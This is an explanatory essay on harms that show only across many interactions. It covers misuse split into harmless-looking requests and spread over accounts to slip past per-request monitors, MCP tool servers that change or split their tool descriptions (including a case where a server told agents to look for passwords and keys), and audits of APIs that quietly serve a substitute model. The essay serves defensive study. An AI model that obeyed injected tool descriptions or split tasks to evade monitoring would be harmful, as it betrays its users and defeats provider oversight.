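# AI failures that show only across many interactions

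## How a harm can be missing from every single interaction

Companies that run AI models use automated monitors to score requests and replies for signs of harm. Some misuse gets past these monitors because no single request contains such a sign. In one case from 2025, people who wanted remote jobs under false identities had language models draft their cover letters and answer their interview questions. Each request was ordinary. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the provider could recognise the fraud only by reasoning over many separate streams of requests.

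The same problem arises when no user intends harm. A server may describe itself differently to different clients, or an assistant may give worse answers to one group of people than to another. In both cases, each reply may still pass inspection on its own.

### The definition

A failure is visible only across interactions when a judge who sees any one of them has no good reason to flag it, while a judge who sees the set does. An interaction is one request to an AI system and its reply, and the judge can be a person or a program. Write x₁, …, xₙ for the interactions, h for the harm, and θ for the probability of harm at which the judge raises a flag. Two conditions then hold together:

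P(h | xᵢ) < θ for every single interaction xᵢ

P(h | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) ≥ θ for the set

The vertical bar means "given". The definition includes the threshold θ because a judge that flagged everything would never miss anything. The threshold has to stay high to limit false alarms.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives a formal model of decomposition, the splitting of a harmful task h into requests that each look harmless. The model, simplified here, describes decomposition in two ways. In logical terms, the requests q₁, …, qₖ are together enough to accomplish h, but no single request is. In terms of probability, the chance of h is near zero given the latest message alone and approaches one given that message plus the whole history before it.

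A user can collect all the parts of a harmful tool without intending harm. A web developer might build a login page, write code that sends email and draft a password-reset notice, all for an honest employer, and the three products would still be enough for a phishing kit. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, favour tracking what a user has obtained over guessing what the user wants, because anyone can claim to be a student with a class project, while a finished login page is harder to disguise. That is a fair point about attackers, but the developer has collected the same parts, so a monitor built on this principle needs some other way to tell the two apart.

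In the extreme case, a single piece reveals nothing about the whole. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to split a secret number into n pieces so that any k of them recover it, while any k − 1 leave every possible value equally likely. With k = 2, the method amounts to drawing a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the height of the secret, and handing out other points on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point can be joined by a line to any height on the axis. (Shamir uses whole numbers modulo a prime, which makes "equally likely" exact, and for larger k the line becomes a polynomial of degree k − 1.) An inspector who examines each piece separately therefore learns nothing about the secret, however skilled they are.

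Harmful tasks seldom split this cleanly. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) bases its defence on the observation that the subtasks of an attack keep subtle features of its objective. Most practical cases lie between Shamir's pieces, which reveal nothing individually, and a request whose harmful purpose is obvious.

Theoretical computer science has a general account of failures like these. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, model a system as the set of all its possible runs. Some rules apply to each run separately. For example, a system obeys "never write to the network after reading a file" if every run obeys it, so an inspector can check the runs one at a time. A hyperproperty is a rule about the whole set, so a run that helps break it in one system may be acceptable in another. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics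 and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, classifies requirements on information flow, knowledge and robustness as hyperproperties.

For some hyperproperties, any violation can be shown with at most k runs. Clarkson and Schneider proved that checking such a hyperproperty reduces to checking an ordinary single-run rule on k copies of the system, side by side. An inspector who has the right k records therefore has a familiar job, and the hard part is getting those records.

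### Four patterns

Outputs that look harmless separately can be harmful together. In one of Isak and Dressman's test cases, separate agent sessions produce a login page for a supposed site migration, a password-reset email and a cleaned-up link, which together make a phishing kit. The pieces can arrive in any order, and the attacker can scatter any number of harmless requests between them. The defender also doesn't know how many pieces to look for. Clarkson and Schneider illustrate this problem with secret sharing. If a secret is split into k shares, k records are enough to prove a leak, but a rule that covers every possible k puts no limit on the number of records an inspector may need. A monitor faces the same problem when an attacker chooses how many pieces to split a task into.

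A piece can also change its appearance between sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes a secret value that enters one session under a name marking it as secret. In a later session, the agent summarises it as neutral prose in a weekly digest. In the session after that, the agent sends it out as an attachment to a status update, with nothing to mark the attachment as coming from a protected source.

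Answers can contradict each other, as when a tool server gives a reviewer one description of its tools and gives the AI agent that uses them another. Each description may be well formed and plausible, so the contradiction shows only when the two are compared. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a rule that also depends on comparing pairs, under which any two runs that look the same to an ordinary user at the start must keep looking the same to that user. Comparing answers is harder with language models because a model may answer the same question differently by chance. One mismatch proves little, so the judge has to compare averages. Even a large sample may never be conclusive for a rule about averages. If a service must keep its mean response time over all runs below a limit, no finite number of slow responses proves that it broke the rule, since enough quick ones could still bring the mean down.

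An attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds, for example by resubmitting a picture with small changes until an image classifier mislabels it. Chen, Carlini and Wagner studied this attack in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Because the service returns only a label, the attacker has to submit many slight variations of the current picture to learn which change helps. These queries are suspiciously similar to each other, which can't be seen by looking at any one of them. Repetition also defeats safeguards that rarely fail. If a safeguard fails on 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

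Signs can build up over time. A person mentions lost sleep in one chat and a quarrel with the family in another, then a week later asks how to find a new home for the dog. Each sign makes it a little more likely that the person is in crisis, so a judge who misses one loses only a little evidence. A judge who misses one part of a phishing kit, by contrast, may miss the part that would have revealed the kit.

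Real cases mix the patterns. In January 2025 a man set off a car bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel. Brown and colleagues (2025) recount that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain rounds of ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. His questions were signs that he was planning something, and the answers were parts of the plan.

### Sessions, accounts and what a monitor keeps

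A session is a series of interactions with a shared context, such as a single chat or one run of an AI agent. Within a session, the model can draw on everything that came before. A new session usually starts with an empty context, but the user still has all the earlier answers. As Isak and Dressman write, "The agent is stateless between conversations, but the attacker is not." An account groups sessions under one identifier, and one person may hold several accounts.

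A stateless monitor judges each interaction or session alone and keeps nothing afterwards. It may read the whole of a long conversation and still be stateless, because it starts the next one with no information from the last. A stateful monitor uses information from earlier sessions or other accounts to judge new ones. Pramod and colleagues compare sessions to messages. If an orchestrating program gives each part of a task to a different agent, a monitor that reads each agent's record separately has the same limitation as one that reads a long conversation one message at a time. The argument for reading the whole conversation therefore also applies to reading the agents' records together.

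Chen and colleagues brought the distinction into the study of attacks on image classifiers, where earlier defences had treated every picture in isolation. Their detector stores each user's recent queries as short lists of numbers, arranged so that pictures that look alike lie close together. When a new query arrives, the detector computes its average distance from the most similar stored queries and reports an attack in progress if that distance falls below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training images would trigger it. Storing numbers instead of pictures saves space and reduces what Chen and colleagues consider the privacy risk of keeping users' pictures longer than necessary.

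In 2025, Brown and colleagues described the equivalent for language models, in which the provider keeps a buffer of past requests and replies under a stable account and blocks the user if the accumulated evidence points to misuse. Their 2026 monitor also compares requests from different accounts.

Keeping state takes computation as well as storage. In a log of 1,000 messages, a monitor that reads each message once reads 1,000 messages, while one that rereads everything up to each new message reads about 500,000. Even a monitor that has the full log can miss what is in it. When Azarafrooz gave a language model the complete log of every session, the model overlooked many attacks, even though the log fit easily into its context.

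### What linking adds

Linking means establishing that separate sessions or accounts belong to the same person or group. A login links the sessions under one account, but linking accounts relies on weaker evidence, such as a shared payment card, a shared internet address or a habit of phrasing. Isak and Dressman collect evidence under a single user ID and assume the attacker uses only one. Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker can open any number of accounts but must supply something for each, such as a valid card or phone number, and they measure their defence by how many accounts an attack uses up. The threat model in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) includes attackers who hide their queries among harmless ones and attackers who submit them through multiple accounts.

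A small calculation shows how much depends on linking requests from the same user. Suppose that one account in 100,000 is malicious, and that a malicious user is 1.3 times as likely as a harmless one to send each request in a log. Suppose also that, within each kind of user, the requests are independent of one another. The odds that the user is malicious start at about 1 to 100,000, and by Bayes' theorem each request multiplies them by 1.3.

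| What the judge sees | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the user is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| One request | 1.3 | about 0.001% |
| Ten requests in one account | about 14 | about 0.014% |
| Forty requests in one log | about 36,000 | about 27% |

Nobody would act on one request, but forty in one log justify a closer look. If the same person spreads the forty evenly over four accounts and nobody links them, each account holds only ten requests and has about a 0.014% probability of being malicious. Lowering the monitor's threshold to that level would not help, because for every malicious account with such a record there would be about 7,000 harmless ones.

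The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. A student writing a thesis on malware may send forty questions that all look faintly suspicious for the same reason, so the ones after the first few add almost no new evidence. If the forty provide only as much independent evidence as ten, the probability falls back to 0.014%.

The assumption can fail in the other direction too. One of Shamir's pieces is equally likely under every secret, so it multiplies the odds by 1. Forty pieces scored separately therefore leave the odds unchanged, even though together they reveal the secret. A monitor that only combines scores can detect a harm when each interaction gives weak evidence of it, but it will miss one that shows only when the interactions are read together. To catch that kind, it has to compare their contents. Isak and Dressman object to a single running score on similar grounds,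 because a monitor that discards the text as it goes has to select what matters before there is enough information to tell.

Mistakenly linking different people's requests also causes harm. If a monitor treats four strangers, each with ten faintly suspicious requests, as one person, the formula gives each of them a probability of 27% instead of 0.014%. The calculation therefore has to include the uncertainty about whether the requests came from the same person.

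Privacy engineers, meanwhile, work to make linking impossible. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) defines unlinkability as an observer's inability to tell whether two items of interest are related. It also lists correlation as a threat to privacy, and its definition includes information that relates to an individual only when someone combines it. A split-up harm has the same structure. A provider that links sessions to find a danger absent from each of them may also learn things about its harmless users that no single session revealed.

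### Why rare harms produce mostly false alarms

At the same rate of one in 100,000, a service with a million accounts has ten malicious ones. A monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless accounts. Even if it catches all ten malicious accounts, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.001%.

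Security researchers call this the base-rate problem. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) illustrates it with a small computer network that has a million log entries and two break-ins a day, with each break-in leaving ten entries. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that never misses needs a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000. If the same detector misses three break-ins in ten, the share of real alarms drops only to 58%. If it never misses but has a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%, and Axelsson expects the security officer to stop paying attention well before it gets that low. In this example, the share of real alarms depends much less on recall, the share of real cases that a monitor catches, than on the false alarm rate.

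Recent monitors are still far from such rates. The detection method ICP, in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), had a recall of 67.6% with its threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on validation data, and 78.7% at 5%. On a million harmless records, a 1% false positive rate would produce 10,000 false alarms. Benchmark figures can hide this problem because benchmarks contain a far larger share of harmful cases than real traffic does. Pramod and colleagues therefore fix the false positive rate in advance and compare how much each monitor catches at that rate.

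Whether longer records help depends on how the monitor uses them. Suppose it scores each interaction separately, wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, and reports any account with at least one flag. If the errors are independent, a harmless user with 1,000 interactions has a 63% chance of being reported. *Monitoring Activations* also notes that long sessions create more opportunities for false alerts. A monitor that weighs the record as a whole can do better. In the example of the forty requests, about one in four of the users who reach 27% is malicious, a large enough share that a human could usefully review those accounts.

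### Three questions for every case

Which records must be compared depends on the failure. For a task split across interactions, they are the requests and replies of one person or group. For a server that gives conflicting information, they are two copies of what should be the same text. For unequal treatment, they are many answers to questions that differ only in who is asking. The type of comparison also determines how many records are needed. Two can expose a contradiction, but detecting a small difference between averages may take thousands.

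Detecting such a harm depends on who can compare the interactions and where the harm collects. A provider sees all the traffic on its own service but none of what the same person sends to a competitor, and a client of a tool server sees only its own copy of the tool's description. Isak and Dressman contrast two cases of harm that collects in different places. In the first, an attacker plants a weakness in a company's code bit by bit, but the company owns the code and a reviewer can read the accumulated changes as a whole. In the second, an attacker extracts harmful material from an AI system bit by bit. Only the attacker has the finished product, so the provider has to reconstruct it from its own records.

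Some checks across interactions require very little stored data. For example, a short fingerprint of an approved text is enough to show that a later version differs. Similarity searches need an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Judging whether forty requests form one plan may require the requests themselves, but some business customers use AI models on the condition that the provider keeps no prompts or replies after processing them. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety systems for those customers evaluate each interaction individually, and that repeated probing of safeguards and coordination across accounts may show only when someone views several interactions together.

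## A tool server that changes its description of itself

AI agents search databases, edit files and send email through programs that other people wrote. The common standard for connecting agents to these programs is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. In July 2026 its maintainers counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A month later the protocol's public registry listed 21,643 servers, according to *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026).

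In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of an AI application that connects to it. When the client requests the list of tools, the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that defines the arguments the tool accepts. A weather tool might have the description "Gets the current weather for a location" and a schema that lists two arguments, a city and a choice of Celsius or Fahrenheit. The client puts this information into the model's context, and the model uses it to decide which tool to call and what arguments to send.

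The description therefore acts as guidance. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out that once this text is in the context, it is indistinguishable from a system prompt, the standing instructions that an application's developer writes for the model. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack in which one server's description altered how an agent used a separate WhatsApp server, which could let an attacker extract the user's entire chat history.

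### Why approval is only a snapshot

A user typically approves a server once, based on the tools it lists at the time. The server can return a different list in any later session, or in the middle of one. The protocol has a notification that tells clients their stored copy of the list is out of date, but *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment* notes that the protocol doesn't require the client to ask the user again. When a malicious server changes a tool's description after the client has approved it, Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull.

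The later description may look as ordinary as the first. *Tool Metadata Poisoning* gives the example of a tool that searches company documents by keyword. The new description adds that the model should include the full text of each document in its response, not just a summary. A reviewer who saw only this version would probably see the instruction as a convenience. But someone who approved the tool when it returned summaries would now get whole confidential documents in the agent's replies, which other systems may log or forward.

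Updates made in good faith can have similar effects. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes a release of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. The old version accepted a command and a time limit. The new one also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, but a company that had written its safety rules for one shell could no longer rely on them.

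An attacker can also spread the change over many releases. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, includes gradual drift, in which small edits that might raise no alarm individually turn a harmless tool into a malicious one. To detect the whole change, a client has to keep the version the user originally approved and compare new versions with it, not just with the previous release.

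### Rug pulls and split views

A rug pull happens when a server changes the description it gives a single client over time. In a split view, the server gives different clients different descriptions at the same moment. The codes in this table stand for fingerprints of the description each client receives.

| Failure | Client A, Monday | Client A, Friday | Client B, Monday | Client B, Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
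| Rug pull | 7c1e | b940 | 7c1e | b940 |
| Split view | 7c1e | 7c1e | b940 | b940 |

Client A can detect the rug pull from its own records. In the split view, the description each client receives never changes, so detecting the split requires comparing what the two clients received.

A server can have legitimate reasons to describe its tools differently to different clients. The Model Context Protocol specification forbids a server to vary its tool list from one connection to another, but allows it to vary the list with the caller's authorization, so that an administrator can see tools that an ordinary employee can't. *MCP server supports client capabilities* (Ackerman, 2025) describes a server that rewrites its schemas to fit each client's technical limits, such as one client's 60-character maximum for tool names.

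### Pinning, step by step

Pinning means storing a fingerprint of an approved definition and rejecting any later version that doesn't match. The client first has to decide which fields the fingerprint covers, because an attacker can change any other field without causing a mismatch. The scheme in *Tool Metadata Poisoning* covers seven fields: name, title, description, input schema, output schema, hints about behaviour (such as "read-only") and limits on execution.

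The client then puts the definition into a standard form, because two programs may write the same data with different spacing or field order, which changes the fingerprint but not the meaning. The scheme uses RFC 8785, a published standard that sorts the fields and fixes how to write numbers and text. Mistakes in this step produce false alarms. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, compared stored fingerprints of registry entries with newly computed ones, but forgot that the original program had trimmed the spaces around each piece of text. As a result, 34 of 781 entries wrongly appeared to be out of date.

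Next, the client runs the standard form through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns text of any length into 32 bytes. Changing one letter produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. The client stores the hash under the names of the server and the tool.

At each later connection, and whenever the list changes during a session, the client repeats these steps and compares the results. If a hash differs, the client withholds the tool from the model until the user approves the new version. The hash shows only that something changed, so the client must also keep the approved text to show the user what changed.

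### What clients do in practice

In April 2025 the software developer Simon Willison urged makers of MCP clients to show users the initial tool descriptions and alert them to any change. Seventeen months later, Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight clients, developer kits and scanners. They ran four of them against a test server that altered a file-reading tool during a session. The server kept the tool's name and description but removed a restriction that had confined it to a sandbox and added an argument for a web address. The official kits for TypeScript and Python sent a call that only the new schema allowed. Vercel's kit did the same by default, although developers can switch on a check that reports changes.

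For the other four products, Ameur and colleagues relied on source code or documentation. VS Code, for instance, ties approvals to the tool's name, so an approval still holds after the tool's definition changes. They could not determine what Claude Desktop and Cursor do, but none of the other six products asked for new approval after such a change. The scanner mcp-scan hashed only the tool's description, so it missed the changed schema. Its developers removed the hash check in a later version.

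ChatGPT has handled published apps more strictly. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, the developer jbrodriguez complained that a small edit to one description did not show up, even after reinstalling. The reply on OpenAI's forum said that ChatGPT keeps a reviewed snapshot of the tools, so even a changed description needs a new submission. OpenAI's documentation instead describes "continuous review" of tool updates for published plugins, so the exact procedure is unclear. Central review spares users the repeated questions but makes them depend on the reviewer.

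### Routine updates cause most alarms

Ameur and colleagues measured how many approvals pinning would require from users. They collected 604 releases of 39 public servers, published over 21 months, and compared each release with the one before. Pinning the full definition would have required 2,004 new approvals of existing tools, or about 3.5 per update. In 807 of these cases, only a description or title had changed. By contrast, at least 76 changes added or widened an argument that carried real authority, such as where to send data. Even most of those were probably new features.

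*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents cope with changing servers, also found rapid change. The latest versions of its servers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. Pinning reliably detects change, but malicious changes are so rare that nearly every alarm is false, and users who have approved dozens of harmless rewordings are unlikely to read the next one closely.

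There are two ways to reduce the number of questions, and each has a weakness. Ameur and colleagues propose asking only when the new schema might permit something the old one did not, which cuts the 2,004 questions to 645. But this rule ignores descriptions, so it would let through the altered document search without asking. *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, a post on the blog trackr.live, suggests checking the server's version number when a description changes. If the version number has changed too, the case goes into a queue for new approval. If it hasn't, the change triggers an urgent alert. An attacker who controls the server can raise the version number too, so this works only if someone reads the queue carefully.

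### How comparing clients exposes a split view

Pinning relies on the first description being accurate. If a client receives a false description on its first connection, it stores the hash of that description, and the check passes every time the server sends it again. A reviewer using another account may see only an accurate description and approve the server.

Clients can detect this by comparing hashes with each other. Suppose a server deceives 1% of its clients. A randomly chosen client has a 99% chance of receiving the honest version, so the probability that a group of 100 includes at least one deceived client is

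1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 300 clients, the chance that the group includes a deceived client rises to about 95%. The group will almost certainly also include a client the server treated honestly, so the two versions will be discovered. But if the server deceives only one client in 1,000, a group of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including a deceived client. If it deceives one in 100,000, the chance is about 0.1%.

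The calculation also assumes that the group is a random sample of all clients. In the current version of MCP, each request carries the name and version of the client program and may carry the user's credentials. A server could use these to deceive only one company's employees, and a group of volunteers from elsewhere would then find nothing. If the employees compared hashes only among themselves, the hashes would match because they had all received the same false description.

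Mismatches can also have innocent causes. While an operator is installing a new release on many machines, one client may reach an updated machine and another may reach one still running the old release. A useful comparison therefore needs the hash, time, client program and authorization level for each reading. The Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* now lets a server label a tool list "public", meaning that it is the same for everyone, or "private", meaning that it belongs to one authorization context. Two clients that receive different public lists at the same time have good reason to suspect a problem. But the official Python kit labels every list private unless the developer changes the setting.

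### Public logs

The web has a similar problem with certificates, the files browsers use to verify a website's identity. Someone who obtained a false certificate could show it to a few visitors while everyone else saw the real one. *VCT* (2026) explains that Certificate Transparency addresses this by requiring certificates to appear in a public log whose entries can't be changed or removed. A website's owner can search the log for certificates they never requested.

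Nobody has to trust the log operator to leave old entries alone. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies only the neighbouring hash at each step from that entry to the root. For a log with a million entries, that is about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A second kind of proof shows that a newer root covers all the old entries unchanged, with new ones added at the end.

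*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) proposes similar logs for changes to servers and their tools. If clients accepted only definitions that appear in the log, a server could still send a false one to 1% of them, but it would first have to put that definition in the log. Others could find it there if they checked, including the server's other users, independent researchers and, if an intruder controls the server, its real owner.

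A dishonest log operator could also show different logs to different people. Clients can detect this by comparing roots, since two roots that no consistency proof can reconcile are evidence of a split view. Each root is a short value that covers every server in the log, so clients don't need to compare a separate value for each server.

### What signatures add

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that providers use a private key to sign each tool's full definition, including its version number and the permissions it needs. The client checks the signature and compares the definition with the one the user approved. If the version number is the same but the content differs, the client reports tampering and asks for new approval. It also asks the user to approve each new version and warns about older ones.

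Signing tool definitions prevents an outsider from impersonating the provider, as long as the provider's key stays secret. It does not stop a dishonest provider from signing a harmful update and relying on the user to approve it without reading. A provider can also sign two different definitions with the same version number and send them to different clients, and both signatures will be valid. Finding this split view requires the clients to compare what they received or use a log. Once someone has found it, the signatures make it easier to prove, because the provider can't blame a forger for the contradiction. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) combines signatures with a log of signed records that the client checks before every tool call.

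The protocol's July 2026 version requires none of this. It does call for servers to list tools in a consistent order, which makes hashing easier, and recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. Any future requirement would also take time to spread. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) notes that the specification sets no date for retiring older versions of the protocol.

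### Whether anyone has been harmed

The security company PolicyLayer found no confirmed rug pull with named victims as of April 2026. Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers and found no openly malicious tool descriptions. That is reassuring about crude attacks, but the scan looked for known patterns in published code, so it could not show what a running server sends to particular clients. Kraishan also found 370 servers that had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping their registry name. Most of these were probably routine migrations, but the registry cannot distinguish a migration from a takeover.

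In August 2026, *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) reported a real campaign in which attackers used public pull requests on GitHub to spread a server called productivity-suite. The server at first offered text formatting and summaries. After a client made three tool calls, it changed its instructions to direct the agent to look for passwords, keys and other sensitive files. A reviewer who read the tool list and disconnected would have seen nothing wrong. If the server counts calls separately for each client, it also produces a split view, in which new clients see the harmless version while established ones see the malicious one. Pinning would catch the change, since every client starts with the harmless version. The campaign shows that attackers use the technique, though an attempt to spread a malicious server is weaker evidence of harm than an identified victim.

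### What comparison reveals, and what it misses

Clients that compare hashes reveal which servers they use, because anyone who can obtain the same description can compute its hash and recognise it. Private tool lists are more sensitive, since they may show what a user is allowed to do. *List TTL Migration*, a guide for developers, warns that wrongly labelling such a list public can leak one user's tools to another. Clients could limit the exposure by comparing only public lists. If a log is used, the server could send the proof with the description, so that the client would not have to query the log about a particular tool.

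A tool's behaviour can change even if its description never changes and is the same for everyone. Bhatt and colleagues describe a wallpaper tool whose provider alters the server code so that it also searches the user's documents for financial information and uploads them. They suggest adding a hash of the interface between the tool and the systems behind it to the signed definition, so that changing the interface would require a new version. But a dishonest provider can keep publishing the old hash. When Ameur and colleagues changed a tool's behaviour without changing its schema, the change got past every rule they tested, including pinning.

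ChatGPT's snapshots have the same limit. A reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission* explains that the tool list is locked when a developer submits an app, but calls still go to the developer's live server. Fixing, or "pinning", the version of a server's software doesn't guarantee that its behaviour stays the same either. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports tests by the security company Corelight in which pinned servers silently downloaded new versions of other software they depended on. To detect a change in behaviour, a client has to compare what the tool does at different times, which may mean sending the same requests many times and testing the answers statistically.

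## An API that serves a different model from the one it names

Most developers use language models through an API, which lets a program send requests to a provider's servers and receive replies. Each request names a model, but the software behind that name can change. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ventor-QTest* that the name is only a claim about which model is running. The provider controls both the text and the metadata in the reply.

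Customers often have little choice but to trust the provider. Even when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers produced by training), few customers can run a large model themselves. The official guide for Kimi K2, an open model, lists 16 GPUs as the smallest standard deployment. A provider can save money on some or all requests by storing the weights with fewer bits, which is called quantization, or by serving an older or smaller model.

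### Why one answer proves so little

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the server usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A model can therefore answer the same question differently each time, and some of its answers can match another model's. Suppose that, when asked for a two-word pub name, the advertised model answers "Red Lion" 30% of the time and a cheaper model does so 40% of the time. Seeing "Red Lion" once multiplies the odds that the API is serving the cheaper model by only 1.33.

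Asking the model what it is also doesn't reliably identify it. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) compared an anonymous endpoint (an address where a provider offers a model) with two public endpoints that it traced to the same model. The public endpoints identified themselves as "Z.ai GLM", while the anonymous one gave no name when asked the same questions. Whoever runs the server can evidently control whether the model gives its name.

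### Comparing two sets of answers

The usual way to detect this is a two-sample test. An auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, such as the published weights running on the auditor's own computer. P is the distribution of the trusted copy's answers, and Q is the distribution of the API's. The auditor assumes that P = Q and rejects that assumption if the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

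Counting how often each exact answer appears rarely works, because two samples of long answers from the same model may have none in common. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore uses a string kernel, a function that scores how similar two pieces of text are. This kernel counts the positions where two answers have the same token. If each word is one token, "Red Fox" and "Red Lion" score 1, and "Red Fox" and "Old Lion" score 0.

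The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) turns these scores into a distance between the two distributions:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here k is the kernel and E means the average. The answers y and y′ come from the trusted copy, z and z′ come from the API, and all of them respond to the same prompt. If P = Q, answers from different sources are on average as similar as answers from the same source, and the MMD is zero. (Some textbooks use the name for the square root of this quantity.)

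Suppose each source gives three pub names:

| Source | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted copy | Red Fox | Red Fox | Red Lion |
| API | Red Lion | Old Lion | Old Lion |

The three pairs within the trusted copy's answers score 2, 1 and 1, an average of 4/3. The pairs within the API's answers also average 4/3. The nine pairs that take one answer from each source score 6 in total, an average of 2/3. The estimated MMD is 4/3 + 4/3 − 2 × 2/3, or about 1.33.

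A permutation test shows whether chance could easily produce an MMD this large. If both sets came from one distribution, it would not matter which answers carried the label "API". The auditor therefore divides the six answers into two groups of three in every possible way and recalculates the MMD each time. Four of the 20 divisions give 1.33 or more, so the p-value is 4/20, or 0.2. Auditors usually reject P = Q only when the p-value is below 0.05 or 0.01.

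Three answers per source are too few. The six answers can be divided into two sets of three in only 20 ways, and the actual division and its mirror image always count toward the p-value, so it can't fall below 2/20 even if the two sets have nothing in common. With ten answers per source there are 184,756 divisions, and the auditor can try a random selection of them.

The power of a test, equivalent to a monitor's recall, is the probability that it flags an API that does differ. Power rises with the number of answers and the size of the difference, and it also depends on the kernel. Suppose one model answers "Red Fox" and "Old Lion" equally often, and another answers "Red Lion" and "Old Fox" equally often. They never give the same answer, but each word appears in each position equally often for both models, so the MMD with this kernel is zero. Gao and colleagues accepted this weakness because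 the kernel needed fewer samples than the alternatives they tried.

### The 2024 audit

Gao and colleagues first tested the method on quantized and watermarked versions they had made of five open models. (A watermark slightly biases the choice of words so that someone can later recognise the text as machine-written.) The 25 prompts asked the models to continue short Wikipedia passages in five languages, in up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten answers per prompt, or 250 from each source, and a 5% false alarm rate, the median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%. Power was much lower for the mildest quantization, which stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32.

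Replacing the whole model was easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test always caught a swap unless both models were from the Llama family. For example, it distinguished Llama 3 8B from Llama 3.1 8B in 76% of trials.

The researchers then audited 31 commercial endpoints that nine companies ran for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each test cost a dollar or less. An endpoint passed if its answers matched those of the published weights at either full or 16-bit precision. Eleven of the 31 failed. The false alarm rate was 1%, so chance alone would produce fewer than one failure on average.

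All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed. Its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the real one as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no audited provider saw the results before publication.

### When only some requests go to a substitute

A provider that replaces the model on only a fraction ε of requests is much harder to catch with the MMD. If R is the substitute's distribution, the API's answers follow (1 − ε)P + εR, and substituting this into the formula gives

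MMD(P, Q) = ε² × MMD(P, R)

At ε = 10%, the distance is a hundredth of what it would be under full substitution. Looking for the few answers that seem out of place is more promising.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, do this by running the advertised model on their own computer and measuring how surprising it finds each answer from the API. For each token, they take the surprisal s, which is minus the logarithm of the token's probability. They subtract the surprisal H that the model would produce on average at that point, and divide the total by its standard deviation:

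z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

The sums are over all tokens in the answer, and σ² is the variance of the surprisal at each token. An answer with z above 3 is a strong outlier.

Detecting a different model is harder because honest providers choose their own settings. A higher temperature, for example, makes the choice of tokens more random and every answer more surprising. Mei and colleagues therefore first find the temperature that brings the batch's average score closest to zero. This removes most of the shift that affects all answers together, but answers from another model still stand out. To set the alarm threshold, they run the advertised model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and choose a number of outliers that each configuration exceeds in at most 5% of simulated audits. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, that number was 7 out of 200.

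The false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest. The test's power depended heavily on the substitute model. This table gives the power for Qwen3.8-27B when 10% of 200 requests went to another model.

| Substitute | Short answers | Longer answers, provider's default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from a third-party provider | 33% | 69% |
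| Previous release, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Related model with a different architecture | 73% | 100% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
| Another company's model | 100% | 100% |

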